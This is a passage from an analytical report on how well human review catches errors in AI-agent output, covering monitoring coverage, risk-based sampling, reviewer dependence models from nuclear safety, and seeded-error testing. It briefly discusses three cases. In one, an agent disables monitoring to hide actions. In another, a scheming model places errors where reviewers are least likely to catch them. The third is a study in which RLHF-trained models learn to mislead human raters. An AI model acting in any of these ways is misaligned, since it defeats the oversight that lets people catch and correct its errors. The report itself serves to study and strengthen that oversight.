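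Suppose a company's agents produce 50 million records a week, its monitor flags 100,000 of them, including 90% of the harmful ones, and people read 50 records. The table shows how coverage varies with the number of harmful records and the way the 50 are chosen.

| How the company chooses the 50 records | Harmful records a week | Harmful records that people read | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all records | 20 | 0.00002 on average | 0.0001% |
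| At random from the flags | 20 | 0.009 on average | 0.045% |
| With a perfect filter | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| With a perfect filter | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

People read one record in a million in every row, but coverage ranges from 0.0001% to 90%. Apollo's percentage therefore can't show whether Anthropic's safety review is weak or strong. Judging that would require estimates of how many harmful records there are, how many the monitor flags, and how many of those the filter discards. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it did not run extensive evaluations of its summarising and human review steps, and they propose testing reviewers with planted flaws.

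In the last row, the filter is perfect but coverage is still only 5%, because 50 readings can include at most 50 harmful records. A review process with fixed capacity may therefore have excellent coverage in a normal week but very poor coverage during an incident. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reading them all at 50 a week would take 100 weeks, although a company would presumably assign more people.

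The first factor also depends on how much the monitoring covers, because a record that no monitor examines counts as unflagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. An agent that wanted to hide something would have a reason to disable the monitoring, so harmful records could be more common among unmonitored records than monitored ones.

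### Selecting by risk

The identity from *Auditing the Judge* shows how much selection helps. If people read a share b of all items, and their selection includes a share c of the harmful ones, then

error rate among unread items = p × (1 − c) / (1 − b)

With random selection, c equals b and the error rate among unread items is still p. A company that reads a random 5% of its changes leaves the other 95% as risky as they were. But a random sample is useful for estimating p, which would require further assumptions if the sample weren't random.

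If the software company reads 5% of its 100,000 changes and the selection includes 60% of the harmful ones, the error rate among the unread changes falls from 1% to 0.42%. That still leaves 400 harmful changes unread, so the company would exceed a limit of ten even if reviewers caught every harmful change they read. To meet that limit, the 5,000 selected changes would have to include at least 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

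*Auditing the Judge* gives some idea of how much selection can improve. Three fairly small language models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. The researchers ranked the answers for review either by the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no" when judging an answer, or by using a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. When reviewers could see only 5% of the answers, the probe's selection included more of the errors in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The median gain of 7.4 points would put 74 more harmful changes a year in front of the software company's reviewers without adding to their reading time.

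But the probes ranked answers less well when the researchers applied them to a different set of problems, so a company would have to train and test a probe on its own work. It should also test the probe at the share of answers its staff can read, because a standard measure of ranking quality averages over every possible share. In one of the six tests, that measure showed no clear difference between the two methods, but at a 5% share the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

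A small technical change can also greatly alter how many items a rule selects for review. *Beyond accuracy* tested eight set-ups of GPT-4o that sorted questions to the British prime minister by topic. Their accuracy was almost the same, from 68.2% to 70.3%. A rule that sent an answer to a person if its confidence score was below 0.99 flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. The range was this wide partly because the software sometimes read the score from a word that came before the final answer. A public body that planned its staffing around one set-up and then changed the prompt could have 45 times as much to review, or almost nothing.

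People don't necessarily choose the right changes to review either. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. He recommended sorting changes by what could go wrong, so that changes to payments, authorisation rules or databases go to an engineer who owns that area. The pharmacy's rule exempted changes under twenty lines from review, so nobody had to read the twelve lines that dropped a permission check. A rule based on the part of the system being changed would have required someone to read them.

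### When a review is worth its cost

Under the cost rule from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the review, K, divided by the loss from an escaped error, M. Suppose a particular item has a probability p₁ of being harmful. If review stops a share d × r of harmful items and does no new damage, the probability afterwards is p₁ × (1 − d × r), so the item is worth reviewing when

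p₁ > K / (M × d × r)

At the pharmacy, a review costs £15, an error that gets through costs £2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, so reviewing a change saves money on average if it has more than a 1.25% chance of being harmful. For a change that could cause £100,000 of damage, the threshold is 0.025%.

If the pharmacy's catch rate fell to 30%, the threshold for ordinary changes would double to 2.5%. Fewer reviews are worthwhile when reviewers miss more errors, so a company that follows this rule also reviews less of its output. This is sensible if the aim is to minimise cost, but it can push the residual risk further above the tolerance. The paper therefore adds limits on the rate of critical errors and on the share of items that staff can review. If no threshold satisfies both, the system isn't fit to release anything automatically. The paper also forbids relaxing the threshold once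 the test results are known.

Lijo asks how long a sensible person would check each item. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the time. Above that level, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

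| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escapes per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

In this model, when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the same number of errors escape review because the worker uses the whole improvement to spend less time reviewing. Nobody in the model is lazy or biased. The result would change if the stakes were higher or checking were easier.

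With the same five-minute search time, detecting 99% of errors takes 23 minutes per item, or about 38,000 hours a year for the software company's 100,000 changes. A worker who minimised total time would check that long only if an escaped error caused a loss of more than 800 hours of work. If the company's losses are smaller than that, meeting its limit of ten escaped errors takes more checking than those losses justify, and the company shouldn't expect reviewers to do that much unprompted.

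The table assumes that the worker knows the true error rate. A worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is would save about 12 minutes per item at high error rates but let through ten times as many errors. With those errors included, the total loss would be 33.5 minutes per item. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer and no human participants, using briefs that each contained nine financial figures. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

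### How queues raise the threshold

The cost of a review also includes the delay to everything waiting behind it. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a standard formula for the average wait before a reviewer starts on an item:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average handling time

Here u is the share of reviewers' time spent reviewing, and v measures how much handling times vary. If a single reviewer spends an average of 15 minutes per change and v is 1, the average wait for a change is one hour when u is 80% and four and three-quarter hours when u is 95%.

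This reviewer could get from 95% back to 80% by approving about one change in six without reading it. The average wait would fall by nearly 80%, and the harm would show only in the errors that escaped. If errors were spread evenly across changes, coverage would fall to 84%, and the reduction factor would be at most about 6.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to keep down the total cost of delays and errors should review less when the queue is long. The reviewer raises the risk threshold for checking an item and spends less effort on each item checked, so both c and d fall when the load is heaviest. In the pharmacy example, if delays raised the full cost of a review from £15 to £60, the threshold would rise from 1.25% to 5%, and a typical change with a 2% chance of being harmful would no longer get a review.

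Some of the errors that get through come back to the same team as repairs, which lengthens the queue again. AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time to do the work by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, reviewing the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and an error that gets through takes five hours to repair. If 10% of tasks come back for repair, using AI takes an average of 45 minutes of human time per task, which helps. If 20% come back, it takes 75 minutes and makes the overload worse.

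These results come from a mathematical model in which reviewers respond optimally. A safety case could avoid the problem by specifying in advance which items need a full review and making everything else wait, but someone would have to accept the delays.

### Checking benefit payments

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-assistance payments in the United States accounts for which cases are reviewed, how many staff can review, and the errors they fail to correct. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of its benefits bill. A state can lower its rate by having experienced staff recheck cases before paying benefits, but they don't have time to check every case.

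The simulation compares two ways for reviewers to use their time. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and the reviewer searches chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Each search takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of fixing the errors in that part. In the other, the reviewer spends five minutes checking each flag from an AI tool. As before, the tool flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors it flags. The simulation also assumes that 80% of the flags point to real errors.

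An hour spent on flags fixes about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). An hour of searching covers six parts of cases. Even if every part contained an error, only three searches would succeed on average, and if one part in ten did, the average would be 0.3.

But a reviewer who checks only the flags can't fix any more errors after checking them all. Suppose there are 100 errors, each in a different case, and 70 of them are visible in the files. The tool flags 56 and the reviewer fixes about 45, so the reduction factor is 1.8 however many hours are left. Searching every part of every case instead would fix 50, for a factor of 2. Checking the flags and then searching all the unflagged cases would fix about 67, for a factor of 3.

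The simulated states show the same pattern. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates of 6% or more, flags alone brought 19 below 6%, searching by risk brought 25, and the combination brought 26. In California, flags alone were enough and took about a tenth of the staff time that searching did. In Massachusetts, the tool ran out of errors it could detect before the rate fell below 6%. Where both searching and the combination succeeded, searching typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

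Only the District of Columbia fell short, needing to remove about 57% of its error dollars when the combination removed 55%. One reason is that the simulation assumed no further search of a case once it was flagged, so a false flag could divert the reviewer from a real error elsewhere in the same file. A safety argument that counted such a file as "reviewed" would overstate its coverage.

All the detection and correction rates are assumptions, and nobody has shown that an AI tool can find these errors so reliably. When Chohlas-Wood changed which types of error the tool could detect, the number of jurisdictions that flags alone brought below 6% ranged from 14 to 27. The combination still cost less than searching in most jurisdictions under every alternative the study tried.

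The required reductions are also small by the standards of a safety case. Even the District of Columbia needed only a 2.3-fold reduction. One state projected that checking cases before payment, using three simple rules to choose them, would cut its error rate by about 25%, a factor of 1.3.

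## What if reviewers miss the same errors the model makes?

Even if reviewers read everything, they can still miss most errors if the AI errs mainly on the items reviewers find hardest. In that case, multiplying the AI's average error rate by the reviewers' average miss rate underestimates how many errors escape, because that works only if the two rates are uncorrelated across items. Adding reviewers also helps less than expected.

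### When averages can be multiplied

Suppose 90% of a team's items are simple and 10% are hard, with the rates shown below.

| Kind of item | Share of items | AI's error rate | Reviewers' miss rate | Escapes per 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 1% | 10% | 90 |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1,400 |
| All | 100% | 2.9% on average | 16% on average | 1,490 |

Multiplying the AI's average error rate by the reviewers' average miss rate gives 0.46%, or 464 missed errors. The true figure is 1.49%, more than three times as high. Using the 16% average miss rate assumes that every item is equally likely to contain an error, but hard items contain 2,000 of the 2,900 errors. Reviewers therefore miss 51% of the AI's errors, and review reduces the risk by a factor of 1.9 instead of 6.3.

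The general result comes from 1980s software research. Engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others, so the versions tend to fail on the same ones. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in the failure rate across inputs.

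Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended this to versions that teams develop by different methods, where an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. Their result also applies to an AI and its reviewers. Let e be the chance that the AI errs on an item and m the chance that a reviewer would miss an error there. Then

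share of items with an escaped error = (average e × average m) + covariance of e and m

The covariance is positive if e and m tend to be high on the same items, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. In the example it is 1.03%, which accounts for the gap between 0.46% and 1.49%. Dividing by the average error rate gives

miss rate on the AI's own errors = average m + covariance / average e

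which is 16% + 35% = 51%.

When the covariance is negative, reviewers catch more of the AI's errors than their average miss rate would imply. If reviewers missed 17% of errors on simple items and 7% on hard ones, their average miss rate would still be 16%, but they would miss only 10% of the AI's own errors.

### What this does to the required rate

The covariance matters when a company measures its detection rate on errors other than its AI's own, such as errors that someone planted evenly across all items or the errors of an older model.

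Suppose the safety case needs a tenfold reduction in errors, so with full coverage and perfect correction the reviewers must detect 90% of the AI's errors. They actually detect 49%, but a test with errors planted evenly across items shows 84%, which makes the shortfall look small. Even if training enabled them to catch every error on simple items, the reduction factor would rise only to 2.1. To reach ten without improving on simple items, they would have to cut their miss rate on hard items from 70% to 10%.

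A new model can also change the detection rate even if the reviewers stay the same. If the new model made no errors on simple items and as many as before on hard ones, its error rate would fall by 31%, from 2.9% to 2.0%. The number of errors that get past reviewers would fall by only 6%, because reviewers were already catching most of the errors the new model avoids.

The worst case is a model that schemes, in the sense used in DeepMind's safety case. It could deliberately put an error where it predicted reviewers would be most likely to miss it. In this example, the relevant miss rate would be at least 70%, whatever the average.

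### Adding more reviewers

Eckhardt and Lee's result also limits the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 75% chance of catching any error in one half of the errors and an 8% chance of catching any error in the other half, the same spread as between the easiest and hardest tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The reviewers work separately and miss any given error independently. The table compares this case with one where all errors are equally hard to catch and each reviewer has the same average detection rate, 41.5%.

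| Reviewers | Errors all of them miss, mixed difficulty | Errors all of them miss, equal difficulty | Reduction factor, mixed | Reduction factor, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 58.5% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 45% | 34% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 6.9% | 3.0 | 15 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.5% | 4.6 | 213 |

The errors left after one review are mostly the hard ones, so a second reviewer misses 78% of them, and a third misses 87% of the rest. The software company would need 47 reviewers per change to achieve its hundredfold reduction, compared with nine if all errors were equally hard. If it could raise detection of the hard errors from 8% to 75%, four reviewers would be enough.

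### Dependence between checkers

Real reviewers also influence each other, because someone who sees a colleague's approval may look less carefully. The nuclear industry has a standard way to allow for this in its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) discuss a worker who is checked by a colleague with the same error rate. Squaring that rate gives the chance that both fail only if their errors are independent, and Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual".

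THERP has five levels of dependence. The formulas below give the second checker's miss rate on errors that the first checker missed, where m is the second checker's miss rate when working independently. The other columns apply the formulas to two checkers who each miss 10% of errors by themselves, except for the last column, which shows the detection rate each checker would need for the pair to reduce errors a hundredfold.

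| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate | With m = 10% | Both miss | Reduction factor | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 10% | 1% | 100 | 90% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 69 | 92.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 44 | 94.7% |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% | 18 | 98.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 99% |

Dependence also limits how much an excellent second checker can help. Even if m were zero, the second checker would still miss 5% of the errors the first one missed at low dependence, 14% at moderate and 50% at high. Adding the second checker therefore cuts the number of missed errors by a factor of at most 20, 7 or 2, respectively.

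Swain and Guttmann chose these formulas by judgement, to give believable answers for nuclear plants. They advise assuming more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities, and between tasks that are close in time or place. They also advise analysts who are unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher one.

Their tax return example shows that the level of dependence also varies with the type of error. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again the same way, the dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, and repeating the sums a day later nearly removes it. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably interpret it the same way the next day, so dependence stays high or complete. Similarly, a second programmer might catch a slip that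 the first overlooked, but both might misread the same vague requirement.

Several checks can fail together if they rely on the same source of information. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three safety instruments with the same test equipment. If each instrument had an independent 1% chance of being set wrongly, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician sets up the test equipment incorrectly 1% of the time, which makes every instrument appear to need adjustment. Swain and Guttmann estimate that, when this happens, the technician becomes suspicious at the second instrument 90% of the time and otherwise adjusts all three wrongly. The chance of three wrong settings is then one in 1,000. Reviewers who all rely on the same faulty test suite, or on the agent's own summary of its work, would have a similar problem.

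### What THERP assumes about checkers

The 1983 edition of the THERP handbook suggests the following miss rates for people who check other people's work:

| Kind of check | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check with something to alert the checker | 5% |
| Check with active participation, such as taking measurements | 1% |
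| Second checker on a routine task | 50% |

THERP gives no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task. If the first checker misses 10% of errors and the second misses 50% of those, 5% get through. These figures are for checks such as whether a valve is in the right position. In most of the experiments on AI errors, reviewers missed more than half of the errors, so a company that used THERP's 10% miss rate for code review would probably be far too optimistic.

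The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses a simpler method called SPAR-H, which keeps THERP's five formulas. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009) reproduces its worksheet, which sets the level of dependence by whether two actions involve the same crew, happen close together in time, happen in the same place and have different cues. Two actions by the same crew, at about the same time and in the same place, count as completely dependent. If the crews differ, dependence is moderate when the actions are close in time and low when they aren't. Read literally, the same-crew rule would give no credit to a second programmer who approves a teammate's decision from the next desk a few minutes later.

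The worksheet also sets a minimum level of dependence for later checkers, which is moderate for the second and high for the third. If each of three checkers would miss 10% of errors working alone, the chance that all three miss an error is then at least 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or 1.3%. Review therefore reduces errors by a factor of at most 80, compared with 1,000 if the checkers' misses were independent.

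Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn against applying this rule too widely. They intend it for a checker who looks over the operator's shoulder, especially if the two trust each other and the check has no form to fill in. They think larger, separate tasks are more likely to be independent, and they ask analysts to justify any dependence they assume. They believe the main cause of dependence is a shared mistaken picture of the situation, which new information can correct.

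For AI review, this suggests that what reviewers see may matter more than how many there are. If an agent wrongly writes in its summary that another part of the program checks permissions, everyone who reads the summary may accept the claim. A reviewer who instead starts from the requirements and tries to open another customer's order could discover the mistake.

### Lower limits on joint human error

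Multiplying enough small probabilities can make human failure look almost impossible, so nuclear analysts often set a lower limit. Whaley and colleagues suggest that analysts should not assign a single human error a probability below one in 100,000. They note that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so a model that went below the limit would have to include causes of failure, such as heart attacks, that it normally ignores.

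*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the lower limit on the joint probability of several human errors in the same accident to guidance that suggested one in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower figure. Later documents sometimes relaxed the limit to one in a million. If the stricter limit applied to review, five independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would already reach it, and a sixth would earn no further credit.

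Presley and colleagues see reasons for a limit. Methods for estimating dependence vary in quality, and none includes every distraction or failure of safety culture that could affect a whole crew. But the same limit can assign the same risk to an accident with two or three chances of recovery as to one with four or five. It can also count a cause twice. If one operator's heart attack could lead to either of two accidents, giving each accident the minimum probability and adding the two probabilities doubles the estimated risk. A plant also can't use a limit to work out what to improve.

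In a newer method from the US Electric Power Research Institute, analysts describe a specific cause that could make several actions fail together. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, give the example of a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. If the analysis finds no other significant shared cause, they recommend giving this error a probability of five in 10,000 when the crew has less than an hour to recover, and five in 100,000 when it has longer and outside help can arrive. They still keep a minimum value for causes the analysis leaves out.

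These limits assume trained crews with alarms and tested procedures, so they aren't estimates for code reviewers. A limit of five in 10,000 would still allow a 2,000-fold reduction, far more than any of the human reviewers described so far achieved. The limits would mainly stop a company from claiming a millionfold reduction because six people approved each change. It is probably more useful to ask what specific cause could make several reviewers fail together. At the software company, that might be an outage, when every reviewer wants the repair released quickly.

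### Testing the formulas

Swain and Guttmann asked others to revise the formulas as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, began to test them with results from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. They express every THERP level as a degree of dependence, a, between zero and one:

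second failure rate after a first failure = a + (1 − a) × m

THERP's low, moderate and high levels of dependence correspond to values of 5%, 14% and 50%. Yang and Park's estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. If their estimates applied to two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors alone, the combined reduction factor would be between 10 and 36. It would be 100 if the reviewers missed errors independently.

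This is weak evidence that THERP's lower levels are too optimistic. Each pair of actions had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and a pair that never failed together would have had an estimate of zero. Yang and Park also assumed that each action would fail one time in 1,000 without dependence, although one of them failed in a third of the trials. If that action was difficult regardless of the one before it, they overestimated the dependence between the two. The students were also performing consecutive actions, not checking each other's work. In a preliminary regression, dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display or involved different types of task. This is a reason to test whether giving two reviewers different tasks reduces their shared misses.

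To estimate the dependence between its reviewers, a company could have two of them separately review the same AI errors and count how many both miss. In the example of mixed difficulty, each misses 58.5% and both miss 45%, so Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of 46%. That is close to THERP's high level, even though neither reviewer influenced the other. The degree for a third reviewer would be 70%, which supports the SPAR-H rule of assuming more dependence for later checkers.

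### The case that people and AI err differently

If people and AI overlook different things, pairing them should help. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in response to a test of how well models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's developers concluded that models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that a model doesn't have to be safe by itself if it works alongside a person. People get tired, focus too narrowly and become used to dangerous routines, and a language model doesn't have these weaknesses.

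In Radpour's main example, a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%. Multiplying the miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3, gives a 6% chance that both miss a hazard, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher who notices only 50%, adding the AI reduces the miss rate from 50% to 15%.

Both results assume that errors are independent. With the same individual miss rates, the share of hazards that both the researcher and the AI miss could range from zero, if they never miss the same hazard, to 20%, if the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses. Under THERP's formulas, the 6% that both miss would become 6.7% at low dependence, 8% at moderate and 13% at high. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and that people may defer to a wrong answer, but argues that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits.

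As evidence, Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This 1.8-fold reduction is useful, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent. Showing that would require comparing the remaining error rate with the separate error rates of the clinicians and the AI.

Radpour's argument also concerns hazards that already exist in a laboratory, whereas an AI makes the errors that its reviewers must catch. It therefore matters whether the AI tends to make errors that people notice. Sometimes it does, as with the misheard words in speech-recognition notes. But automated tests and better models may remove the conspicuous errors first, leaving reviewers with a larger share of subtle ones.

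Training can have the same effect. Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, which rewards a wrong answer if the rater doesn't notice the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers from models before and after this kind of training. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, although the models had not become better at either.

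### Computer-aided mammography

The assumption of independence can also fail because people change how they work when they have a machine to help them. Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi studied this with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The radiologist still decides whether to recall the patient, so the chance of missing a cancer is

(share the software marks × reader's miss rate on those) + (share it fails to mark × reader's miss rate on those)

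Radpour's 6% is the result if people catch every hazard the AI points out and still miss only 20% of the rest. Suppose instead that they dismiss 5% of the correct warnings and, because they search less carefully when there is no warning, miss 40% of the other hazards. They would then miss 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 15.5%, of all hazards. If they missed two-thirds of the hazards the AI didn't point out, the AI would bring no benefit, even if they accepted every correct warning.

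*Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found signs of such a change. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's output, and 19 others judged them without it. Half of the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers on average, and the gap was largest for the cancers it hadn't marked correctly. The study doesn't show that the software does harm overall, because the two groups were different people and the software would have been right more often in ordinary use.

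*How to Discriminate between Computer-aided and Computer-hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a larger experiment in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without the software. The original analysis found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that, with the software, the 44 less discriminating readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most discriminating readers detected 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The second result depends on very few readers, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the data, so they called the analysis exploratory. If the pattern is real, a company that adds an AI assistant could make its best reviewers worse at catching the difficult errors it most needs them to catch.

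### AI reviewers as another layer

A company can also have an AI review the output before or alongside people. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 pieces of code with proven security flaws back to the models that wrote them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o recognised 67% of its own flawed code, and Mistral Large recognised all of its own.

A model can therefore recognise many flaws that it failed to avoid while writing, so its errors as a writer and as a reviewer are not completely dependent. If someone fixed every flaw that the models recognised, the reduction factor would be 4.7. But all 89 pieces were vulnerable, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate, and a company can't tell from it how much work such a reviewer would create.

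Adding more checkers of a similar kind may not help. In the same research, six conventional code-analysis tools together missed 88 of 90 proven flaws, so using all six reduced the risk from such flaws by only about 2%. Most of the flaws involved arithmetic that exceeds the computer's number range, and none of the tools detected that problem. The tools caught two flaws only because a rule flagged a different, risky function in the same code.

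Human reviewers may be better able to catch what an AI reviewer misses, but nobody has measured how much their misses overlap for these flaws. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 21% of harmful changes and people miss 61%, as programmers did with silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If the misses are independent, 13% of harmful changes escape both reviews and the reduction factor is 7.7. At THERP's high level of dependence, the factor is 5.8. If people miss everything the AI misses, the factor is 4.7, the same as with the AI reviewer alone.

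People would have to catch 53% of the errors that the AI reviewer missed for a tenfold reduction, and 95% for the hundredfold reduction that the software company needs. As with automated tests, the safety argument depends on how many of the errors that get past the earlier check are caught by people.

People may also search less carefully once they know an AI has approved a change, as the mammography readers may have done with unmarked cancers. The company could prevent this by hiding the AI reviewer's verdict until the person has decided. It could then investigate anything that either of them flagged, but that would mean more false alarms. If each flagged 5% of harmless changes independently, the company would have to investigate almost 10% of them.

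## How could a claimed detection rate be demonstrated?

A company can demonstrate a detection rate by planting known errors in its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 99% of errors, the company would need them to catch 299 independent planted errors out of 299. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes only 29 out of 29, but showing 99.9% takes almost 3,000 planted errors, all caught, and few companies could plant that many.

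### Running a seeded-error test

The software company needs its reviewers to catch 99% of harmful changes. It could test them as follows:

1. Define the harm. The company writes down which flaws count as harmful and what a reviewer must do to get credit. For a missing permission check, "please look at this again" wouldn't count, but a comment that names the missing check would. The company also fixes the number of planted errors and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
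2. Build realistic errors. Good sources are changes that caused past incidents and flawed drafts that the agents really wrote. The company keeps a clean version of each planted change, so that the difference between the two versions is the answer key.
3. Mix them into normal work at a stated rate. If the company plants 299 errors over a year, reviewers get about six a week among roughly 1,900 real changes. The release software holds a hidden list of the planted changes and refuses to deploy them, so a miss can't hurt a customer.
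4. Score each stage separately. For each planted error, the company records whether a person opened the change, whether they identified the error, and whether the version they finally approved was safe.
5. Compute a confidence bound, and use the bound in the safety case instead of the raw percentage.

Suppose the company plants 100 errors, each in a different change. People open 90 of these changes, identify 72 of the errors and properly fix 63. Coverage is then 90%, the detection rate is 80% and the correction rate is 87.5%. The share stopped is 63%, which would be a reduction factor of 2.7. But with only 100 errors, the company can only be 95% confident that the true share is above about 54%, so it has demonstrated a factor of 2.2.

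The count of 63 in 100 already includes coverage, detection and correction, so a company that needs only the product of those three rates can calculate one confidence bound from the count instead of combining three uncertain estimates. It would still need the separate rates to know what to improve.

Mistakes can occur both in planting errors and in scoring reviewers' answers. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found both kinds when testing AI code reviewers on eight files with planted defects. Kwon's original hand-scoring had recorded six verdicts on four runs that produced no answer. A later set of false claims had labels and an ordering that showed which ones were false, so Kwon discarded it and built another. A software company would reveal its planted changes in the same way if they all came from one unfamiliar account.

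### How many errors to plant

If reviewers detect a share d of errors and each outcome is independent, the chance that they catch all n planted errors is dⁿ. For 95% confidence, a team that only just fell short of the claimed rate should have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(d)

For 90%, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. If the reviewers miss one error, the company also has to count the ways in which a team could miss exactly one, and the condition becomes

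dⁿ + n × (1 − d) × dⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The table gives the number of planted errors needed for 95% confidence.

| Claimed detection rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

If the software company's reviewers miss one of 299, they have demonstrated a detection rate of about 98.4%. That is a 63-fold reduction, which falls short of the hundredfold reduction the company needs.

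Reviewers who are good enough can easily fail the test. A team that detects 99.5% of errors has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 planted errors. If the company plants 628 and allows two misses, that team's chance of passing rises to 39%, and the chance for a team that detects 99.9% of errors rises from 74% to 97%. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer to good reviewers, but the company has to choose the size beforehand. If it adds more errors whenever its reviewers fail, an inadequate team gets several chances to pass.

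Reviewing 299 planted changes at 15 minutes each takes about 75 hours, which is practical. But the company has ten severe errors a year, and its reviewers must detect 99.9% of them to keep the chance of a serious leak below 1%. Demonstrating that rate would take 2,995 planted severe errors, about 300 times the number that occur in a year. Planting mild errors instead wouldn't help, because reviewers may detect them at a very different rate.

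The same arithmetic applies to checks on the scoring. Kwon had a second AI model re-judge 40 of the first model's verdicts, and the two agreed on all 40. This shows only that the disagreement rate is probably below about 7% (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). The scorer's reported error rates were around 1% or less, so 40 verdicts were far too few to confirm them.

### Repeated trials

The sample sizes in the table assume that every planted error is an independent trial. Kwon's results show how much can depend on this assumption. Kwon ran four versions of an AI review process three times each on the same eight files, giving each version 24 chances to find a defect. One version succeeded 22 times and another 14 times. If the 24 chances were independent, two equally good versions would show a gap that large only 1.7% of the time.

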